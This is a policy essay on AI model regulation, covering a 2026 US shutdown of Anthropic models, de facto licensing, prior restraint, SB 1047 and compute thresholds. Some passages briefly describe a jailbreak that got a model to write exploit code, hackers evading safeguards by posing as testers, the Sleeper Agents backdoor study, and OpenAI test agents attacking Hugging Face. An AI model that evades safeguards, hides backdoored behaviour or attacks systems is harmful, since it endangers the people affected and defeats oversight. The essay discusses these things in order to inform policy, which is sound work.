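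A more promising start would be an agreement not to publish the parameters of models that agreed tests show to have dangerous hacking or biological capabilities. It would need no inspectors, because both governments could see when a model was published and test it themselves. They would discover a violation only after the parameters were out, but each would know the other could respond by abandoning the agreement. China might want something in return, such as access to chips. The United States would have to accept the same limit on its own companies, which would be easier while its most capable models are closed.

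## Can governments be trusted with the power to hold back a model?

An official with the power to hold back dangerous models could also use it against a harmless one, for example to punish a developer who has annoyed the president. This objection applies mainly to rules that let the government decide when a company may release a model. The United States got something close to such a rule in the summer of 2026, although Congress had passed no law requiring it and the White House denied that the rule existed.

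### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners.

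The order includes a promise that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The promise covers only that section, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company can't sue officials for breaking the promise.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern behind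 it.

The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to find flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. It adds that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong" both before and after the repair.

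Anthropic obviously wants people to believe this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports no details of that evaluation, so outsiders can't easily compare the two accounts.

The next few weeks went as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
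| 25 June | News breaks that two White House offices have asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 26 June | OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government has approved; Commerce lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 7 July | After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announces a public launch for 9 July |
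| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes the review framework but doesn't publish it |

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request to OpenAI as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the public doesn't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute has done some of the best outside testing of American models. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

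### Is this licensing?

After news spread that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official is right in a narrow sense, since nobody has pointed to a law that required OpenAI to wait.

Refusing would still have been risky. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path. OpenAI had seen Commerce use those tools on its main rival two weeks earlier. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI calls the limited launch a "short-term step" and objects to making such a process the "long-term default".

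Kessler's remark is better evidence than any analyst's label, but the analysts agree to an unusual degree. When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, who served for a time in the Trump administration, predicted that it would lead to involuntary licensing. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. On the left, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as a sign that the policy wasn't just about Anthropic.

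In some ways the arrangement was worse than licensing. A company applying for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. But the list of organisations with early access to GPT-5.6 wasn't public, and others that wanted to join had no way to apply, as the law firm Steptoe points out.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group on the right. They accepted that the government might need to keep parts of it secret, but not the standards or how the process works.

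### What can go wrong when officials decide case by case?

A company can't prepare for a test if it doesn't know what the test requires. Ball argues that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements in June. Ball adds in the same essay, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that a frontier model earns good profits only until competitors catch up, so each week of delay cuts into the short time the developer has to recover its costs.

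Officials can also use a company's need for approval to demand other things. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, among other conditions, according to a letter that DW describes. Anthropic has also promised to give officials early access to important models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for government research. These promises are sensible, and none that it published concerns political content. But a company would find it hard to refuse an unreasonable demand while its best product is off the market.

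Turner Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, expects such demands to grow. A government might begin by asking for safeguards against hacking and later ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites China, where officials introduced algorithm registration as a light requirement and later withheld approval until a model's political content satisfied them. American courts would resist this far more than Chinese ones, but they could do little about a demand that an official made privately and a company quietly accepted.

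Loesel proposes voluntary testing by CAISI instead. GPT-5.6 went through roughly that process, and OpenAI still waited for the result before launching. Voluntary testing can turn into an approval requirement if officials have some other way to punish a company that refuses.

Governments could also use this power to favour their allies. Being one of the first 20 companies to use a model is valuable, especially if the model is good at finding flaws in competitors' software. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or who holds back one company's model while approving a rival in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but a secret list of who gets early access would make it hard to find out.

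#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious accusation is that the government used this power to retaliate against a company. In February 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Four months later, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's newest models off the market. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was targeting the company.

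The evidence is mixed on whether the government singled out Anthropic. Officials gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, which looks like unequal treatment. But according to Bove, they had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable before ordering it to. They also restricted OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, and lifted Anthropic's restrictions within three weeks. Steptoe reports that Ball couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

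The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions too. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

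These cases show how hard it is to prove a bad motive when officials can cite national security, but they concern government purchasing and don't settle why Commerce acted in June. A rule requiring Commerce to give its reasons at the time would have helped Anthropic and an innocent official equally.

#### Who would judge the models?

Even honest officials need to understand what they are approving. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that one senior White House AI adviser had stepped back and another was about to leave. It also reported that the national cyber director was losing his head of policy and arguing with the Treasury secretary over who should respond to AI threats.

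Commerce didn't seek formal agreement from other departments before writing to Anthropic. Kessler said it didn't have to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences. Another department might have asked the obvious question of whether other models could do the same thing.

CAISI has technical experts and tested both companies' models. But OpenAI sent its own specialists to Washington to answer the government's questions, and Anthropic has promised to lend staff and computing power. Relying heavily on such help makes capture more likely. The executive order provided no new money to hire independent experts, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the testing will get.

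### The case for an emergency power

If the Amazon researchers had found something much worse, such as a simple trick that gave anyone the full hacking ability of Mythos, few people would have wanted officials to wait for Congress to pass a law. A purely voluntary system would also have failed if the developer had refused to cooperate.

On the night it switched off its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress, one of the administration's harshest critics, thinks the June order may have been legitimate and says Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily.

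Export controls are a poor substitute for such a law because they apply to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a hospital in Canada lost it. The order protected Americans from misuse by other Americans only because Anthropic could not make that check. It also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, including any the company needed to fix the problem.

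The episode weakens the argument that having no AI law keeps governments from abusing their power. Within 17 months of entering office, an administration that opposed AI regulation used a 2018 statute to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after only a request. Just Security argues that unless the government adopts broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to issue more private orders like this one. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) also treats the shutdown as evidence that the country needs a more stable system.

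But a new law could make things worse if it just added to officials' powers. Anyone who fears abuse should support a law only if it also limits the improvised powers officials already use.

### Did Commerce have the legal authority?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on two parts of export law. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it a strange basis for an order that covered every foreigner in the world.

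It is harder to say whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't. A user in Paris who sends Fable a question receives an answer, but not the model's parameters. The Commerce Department itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet wasn't an export. Congress is also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests they don't already cover it.

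The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The danger is real, but existing rules make the argument hard to defend. For example, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person can work out some of its source code.

A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew it a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. The 2018 statute also exempts most export-control decisions from the law normally used to challenge agencies, so opponents have to argue that officials had no such power at all or that they violated the Constitution. An order can therefore achieve its purpose before a judge rules on it, even if the legal authority for it is doubtful.

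### Are model weights speech?

A law passed by Congress would solve the problem of authority but could still conflict with the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If a model counts as speech, a rule that forbids a company to publish it without approval looks like a prior restraint.

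No court has settled whether it does. The nearest precedent is a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A district court and then a panel of appeal judges sided with him, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion before it could become binding. The panel had also distinguished source code, which programmers read, from code that only machines use.

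Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, because nobody can read an idea in them. They think the amendment probably does protect text that people create with a model. Ball, cited in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, puts more emphasis on the text and says it should count for quite a bit that the technology is a large *language* model. Neither view is neutral, since Mark and Scher work for organisations worried about dangerous AI and want approval rules to survive in court, while Ball wants opponents to challenge the June restrictions.

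Even if models are speech, the government could sometimes require approval. Mark and Scher distinguish two situations:

- A ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger, which courts almost never accept.
- A review of models before release would be an administrative prior restraint, like the boards that once reviewed films. In 1965 the Supreme Court allowed such boards only if they decided quickly, went to court themselves to stop a film, and bore the burden of proof.

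The court has also objected to unlimited discretion. In 1988 it struck down an Ohio city's rule that let the mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on public property, because the rule set no real limits on the decision. The publisher didn't have to prove that the mayor had abused the power. So if models are speech, a secret framework is much easier to challenge than a strict public one. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes including First Amendment protections in any licensing law without waiting for courts to decide.

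### What can agencies do without Congress?

Agencies can test models that companies volunteer, publish guidance, set conditions on what the government buys, and control exports within the limits of existing law. They probably can't create a general licensing system. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. Judges often give presidents more freedom on national security, but Mark and Scher still conclude that approval rules for AI would need a new statute.

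Open-weight models may be harder to regulate than closed ones, because publishing parameters looks more like speech than selling access does. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate them.

Speed is another problem. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain their final decision, which often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher worry that this is too slow for AI. Congress could set the main limits itself and let an agency update the technical tests quickly, as long as companies can challenge the results.

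### Which safeguards would help?

A statute could let officials stop a dangerous model quickly and still make that power hard to abuse. The most common proposals each address a different objection:

| Safeguard | What it would have meant in June 2026 | Objection it meets best |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Commerce would have had to name the dangerous ability and explain why Fable crossed the line | Nobody knows the requirements, so officials can favour some companies |
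| Deadlines | OpenAI would have known the latest date on which its wait would end | Officials can use delay to win concessions |
| Judicial review | Commerce would have had to defend its evidence before a judge | Officials can punish companies they dislike |
| Expiry dates | The order would have lapsed unless officials justified it again | Temporary powers become permanent |

Published criteria might look like the scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If eight other models really could do what Fable did, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on how much it adds to existing tools. The companies shouldn't have the final say on the scale, because they have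 an interest in low scores.

The law should specify what happens if officials miss the deadline for reviewing a model. It could treat the model as approved, as US law did for new drugs before 1962, or as refused. Automatic approval limits delay better, but it is dangerous if the agency has too few staff. One compromise is to require approval only for models that have already crossed a published danger threshold, and let all others go ahead unless officials object in time.

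Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately in an emergency for 14 days, with written reasons, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to go to court by 26 June to keep Fable off the market. The judge could have examined classified evidence in private and asked CAISI's experts what they had found.

Judicial review offers only partial protection, because judges often defer to officials on national security. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress override a restriction, but this check is limited because Congress would normally have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

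None of these safeguards gives the government enough people who understand the models, and an agency without such people might approve everything or delay everything, however good its procedures are. The safeguards also need to apply no matter which legal power officials use, as the Center for American Progress proposes. Otherwise, an official who can't meet the new law's standard of evidence could send another export-control letter instead.

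## Why regulate models rather than their uses?

Criteria, deadlines and judges can limit how officials use a power to stop models, but legislators also have to decide what that power covers. Until 2023, most AI laws and proposals covered particular settings, such as policing or power plants. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that such rules are useful but miss some of the most severe risks. Its 24 contributors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave three reasons to regulate models before they reach such settings: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is on sale, and models spread quickly.

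"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) proposes regulating any general-purpose model that could have dangerous capabilities, because no one can know whether a model has them until someone tests it. It recommends safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement. It says licensing might become necessary but would have been excessive for the models of 2023.

### Capabilities nobody planned

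A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Even so, a general-purpose model can do so many things that nobody can test them all, and users keep finding more. For example, users discovered that some models solve harder problems when told to reason step by step.

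Claude Mythos is a recent example. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic, their employer, didn't explicitly train the model to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, the company had described its Opus 4.6 model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 turned flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

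The change wasn't a complete surprise, because the AI Security Institute had watched AI models' hacking skills improve quickly since 2023. The biggest jump was in exploiting flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies a different claim, that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic won't release the details. Rules for banks or hospitals would have given Anthropic no reason to check before release how well the model could exploit flaws, whereas a duty to test it would have.

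Testing once isn't enough, because customers can add tools to a model or train it further. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a shorter risk assessment about every three months after release.

### Misuse after release

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a request can look the same whether it comes from a security tester or an attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. They had got past its safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences.

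Hacking was already illegal, so a new rule against using AI for it would hardly have deterred the attackers. A rule on models applies to the developer, so it doesn't depend on criminals obeying it. In this case, Anthropic could see what the attackers' accounts were doing and close them, though only after some of the attacks had succeeded.

The difficulty of preventing misuse also limits model-based rules, since a law can't create a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. Anthropic said in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos. A law can still require a developer to delay release or restrict access. Anderljung and colleagues would base release decisions on test results. A model with no severe risks could be released to everyone, while one with some dangerous uses would need identity checks on customers and limits on further training.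 A model whose dangers the developer couldn't control would not be released, and the developer should consider deleting it.

### How quickly models spread

Running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse a powerful model than can build one. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted its parameters on public websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though the result was weaker than ChatGPT.

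Anderljung and colleagues estimated that other companies usually reproduced or improved on a new result within one to two years. The gap has since shrunk to a few months, as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed.

This supports the claim that models spread quickly, but also limits what a rule on American models can achieve. The rule matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's parameters.

### Harm before there is a customer

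Some of the best evidence for early intervention emerged after 2023. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test at OpenAI, so rules for banks, hospitals or other customers would not have applied to it.

In a milder example, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking Mythos's behaviour before letting staff use it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only during the internal use that followed. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

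Supporters of use-based regulation could reply that an internal test is itself a use that the law could regulate. But that rule would apply to the developer before release, so it would differ from model-based regulation mostly in name. It is harder to say whether the law should focus on the model being tested or, as supporters of entity-based regulation argue, on the company's testing practices.

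### Who can find and fix the problem?

A hospital that buys access to a model sees the model's answers but not its training data. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that developers are better placed to find and respond to dangerous capabilities, because they can change the training data or teach the model to refuse.

A developer's greater access to its model is especially important when harmful behaviour is hidden. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can write safe code when told the year is 2023 and insert flaws when told it is 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A customer who tested the model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. The developer might also have missed the behaviour, since nobody can simply read it from the model's parameters, but it could have searched the training data and retrained the model.

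*From Turing to Tomorrow* adds that thousands of businesses may come to depend on the same few models, so a single fault could affect all of them at once. Governments supervise the largest banks for a similar reason.

No one can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, sorted AI systems largely by their intended purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added a chapter on these models before the Act passed.

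Finally, it is easier to supervise a few developers than millions of users. Anderljung and colleagues accept that this advantage depends on training being expensive. If millions of people could build frontier models, they say, governments might have to concentrate on dangerous uses and on protecting people from them. The cost of training frontier models has risen since 2023, which keeps the number of developers small. But building a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, so a rule that covers seven companies today would later have to cover many more to control the same capability.

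Governments can regulate both models and their uses. *From Turing to Tomorrow* uses the example of medicine to answer people who want to regulate only uses. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe, a doctor has to prescribe it properly, and the patient may not sell it to someone else. The example supports combining rules better than it supports requiring approval of models, because regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses, and a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses.

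### What SB 1047 would have required

California nearly enacted a law based on these arguments in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually called SB 1047, was authored by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. The table summarises the final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

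| Part of the bill | What it said |
|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations of training compute, costing over $100 million |
| Modified models covered | At least 3 × 10^25 operations spent on further training of a covered model, costing over $10 million |
| Before training | Protect the model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol |
| Before release, or internal use beyond testing | Test for the ability to cause critical harm, keep records that let others repeat the tests, and add safeguards |
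| Prohibited | Releasing the model, or using it beyond testing, if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Every year from 2026 | Hire an outside auditor and publish the report, with some redactions |
| After a safety incident | Tell the state attorney general within 72 hours |

The law would have covered a developer only if it exceeded both the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the cost threshold of $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the amounts of compute, but the cost threshold would have risen only with inflation. As computing got cheaper, a start-up might have passed 10^26 operations for much less than $100 million and not been covered.

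"Critical harm" covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The same threshold applied to harm from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Comparable harms also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer wouldn't have been responsible for harm from a model repeating what was in a chemistry textbook.

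A developer's central duty was to take reasonable care to prevent these harms, and it didn't have to prove that its model was safe. In a lawsuit, the court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how thoroughly it had investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of similar companies. That comparison could have helped a careless company if its rivals were careless too, though under the bill none of these factors was conclusive.

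The shutdown requirement caused much of the argument. Under the final text, a developer had to be able to stop training a model and switch off every copy it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers could therefore still legally publish a model's parameters, provided they first took reasonable care over what others might do with them.

The attorney general could have fined a developer up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million in computing, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and then $150 million. The bill would also have let courts order a company to stop, and cancelled any contract that shifted the developer's liability under the law to its customers.

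Companies renting out large computing clusters would also have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to cut that customer off.

If SB 1047 had been in force in July 2026, it would probably have covered the model behind the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have stopped OpenAI's test. The bill's ban on unreasonably risky use exempted "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. OpenAI would still have had to protect them against misuse and take reasonable care. If the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, OpenAI would also have had to report it by 23 July, three days after it realised its agents were responsible.

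### Who supported it and who opposed it?

Wiener described the bill as a "commonsense measure" that would make companies keep promises they had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it because they took the risk of catastrophe seriously, and Elon Musk also supported it. Anthropic had asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. After the legislature made some of them, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

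Linklaters reports that OpenAI said the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California" and wanted Congress to set the rules. Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who later helped lead the California report on frontier AI, warned that it would harm American innovation. She also argued that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage people from sharing models openly. Fortune (2024) notes that Li's own AI company had raised $230 million.

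### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a state might need to act without Congress, but he made two main criticisms of the bill (Newsom, 2024).

Newsom objected that the law covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of where people used it. He wanted the law to consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

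These criticisms point to different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, the law can still regulate models but needs a better way of identifying the dangerous ones. If the danger comes from the setting in which a model is used, the law should regulate uses.

Some evidence supports the concern about small models, since criminals could misuse some specialised AI tools for biology. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left specialised models out of their proposal. They argued that someone who builds a tool to design toxic chemicals knows what it is for, so narrower laws can deal with it. That argument works less well for a tool built for medicine, whose makers may not expect the danger.

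The criticism about settings is less convincing for catastrophic risk. The criminal in the earlier example isn't working in a high-risk environment that a regulator could inspect, and OpenAI's agents weren't deployed anywhere. Newsom's remark about basic functions also exaggerates the burden. The duties applied to the model's developer, so a small business using the model to summarise emails would have had none. But the developer would still have had to test the model even if every customer used it only for email.

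Mowshowitz replied in his newsletter, thezvi, that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That description plays down the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban could have cost a company far more than writing a policy.

Only some of the objections to SB 1047 would apply to every model-based law:

| Objection | What it is really about |
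|---|---|
| The duties are the same in every setting (Newsom) | Model-based regulation as such |
| Developers can't predict every misuse (Li) | Model-based regulation as such, though a duty of reasonable care doesn't require perfect prediction |
| Size is a poor guide to danger (Newsom) | Drafting, since a law could use another trigger |
| Nobody can shut down published copies (Li) | Drafting, and the final text didn't require it |
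| Congress should set the rules (OpenAI) | State regulation of any kind |
| Innovation and talent would suffer (OpenAI, Li) | Any burdensome regulation |

Open-weight developers also objected that, before publishing a model, they would have had to consider what strangers might do after removing its safeguards. Better drafting couldn't have resolved this deeper complaint. Supporters of model-based rules consider that requirement the purpose of the law, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Opponents think it makes toolmakers responsible for other people's crimes.

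The drafting also had smaller faults. Read literally, the bill's definition of a modified copy included a model that someone had trained further only if the extra training cost more than $10 million, but removing a model's safeguards can cost far less. The developer still had to consider such changes in its tests, but the definition could have led to legal disputes.

### Doesn't the same skill repair the flaws?

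A law that keeps a model off the market blocks its beneficial uses along with its harmful ones. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, can help a criminal break in or help the hospital repair it. Carlini and colleagues accept that the same improvements made Mythos better at both attacking and fixing software. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as defenders did from earlier automatic tools.

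Defenders have already benefited. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. By October, Anthropic's project to share Mythos with defenders had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

People who want to regulate models reply that finding software flaws has become much faster than repairing them. In May, Anthropic reported that open-source maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had told them about. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. If everyone had received Mythos at once, criminals could have started exploiting flaws immediately, while volunteers were still repairing them.

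The queue has grown since then. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Almost 12,000 of the findings and 15 of the fixes were new since September. VulnCheck sells security services, and its count is incomplete. Mozilla alone had fixed more than 217 by May, though *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents that number as the result of the whole project. Some of the findings were duplicates or mistakes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

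Companies repair their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This supports the objection, because defenders can fix many flaws quickly if they have both the model and the staff. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, though restricted access to Mythos may be one reason.

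The objection is therefore a good argument against banning a capability, but a weaker one against controlling who gets it first. SB 1047 did not ban models that could find flaws. Its test was whether the risk of critical harm was still unreasonable after the developer had added safeguards, and early access for defenders could have been one of them. But early access helps only if someone uses the time to fix flaws, so a law that delays a model's release should also pay people to fix the software that volunteers maintain.

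## How can a law identify a dangerous model?

A law on models needs a way to decide which ones it covers. SB 1047 relied on the computing power and money spent on training, and Governor Newsom objected that size is a poor guide to danger. The main alternative is to use what a model can do. Capability is much more closely related to danger than training compute is, but it is also much harder to measure.

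### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

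Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but at only about a third of California's 10^26, so its developer would have extra duties in Europe and none under SB 53. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used nearly the same amount of training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

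A cloud company could check the estimate against its hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, the training run would take 19,000 of these chips ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

### Compute as a first filter

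Heim and Koessler are the best-known defenders of compute thresholds, but they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually brings more capabilities, and more capabilities usually bring more risk, but any of these links can fail. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute mainly to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and use the test results to determine most of the safeguards.

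Compute suits this purpose because the developer knows how much it will use before training begins, so the law can require protection against theft from the first day. A cloud company can verify that amount without seeing the developer's data or designs. A high enough threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. A developer who simply cuts compute to avoid the law ends up with a weaker model.

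Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, without requiring proof that a particular platform is harmful.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the most detailed case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work, and that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. In one of her examples, Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than a Llama 3 model with 8 billion.

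Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Meta's small model, but by the rule of thumb it used about five times as much training compute, because Meta trained its model on about four times as much text. Even so, a threshold set between the two would have covered Falcon, the weaker model, and missed Meta's stronger one.

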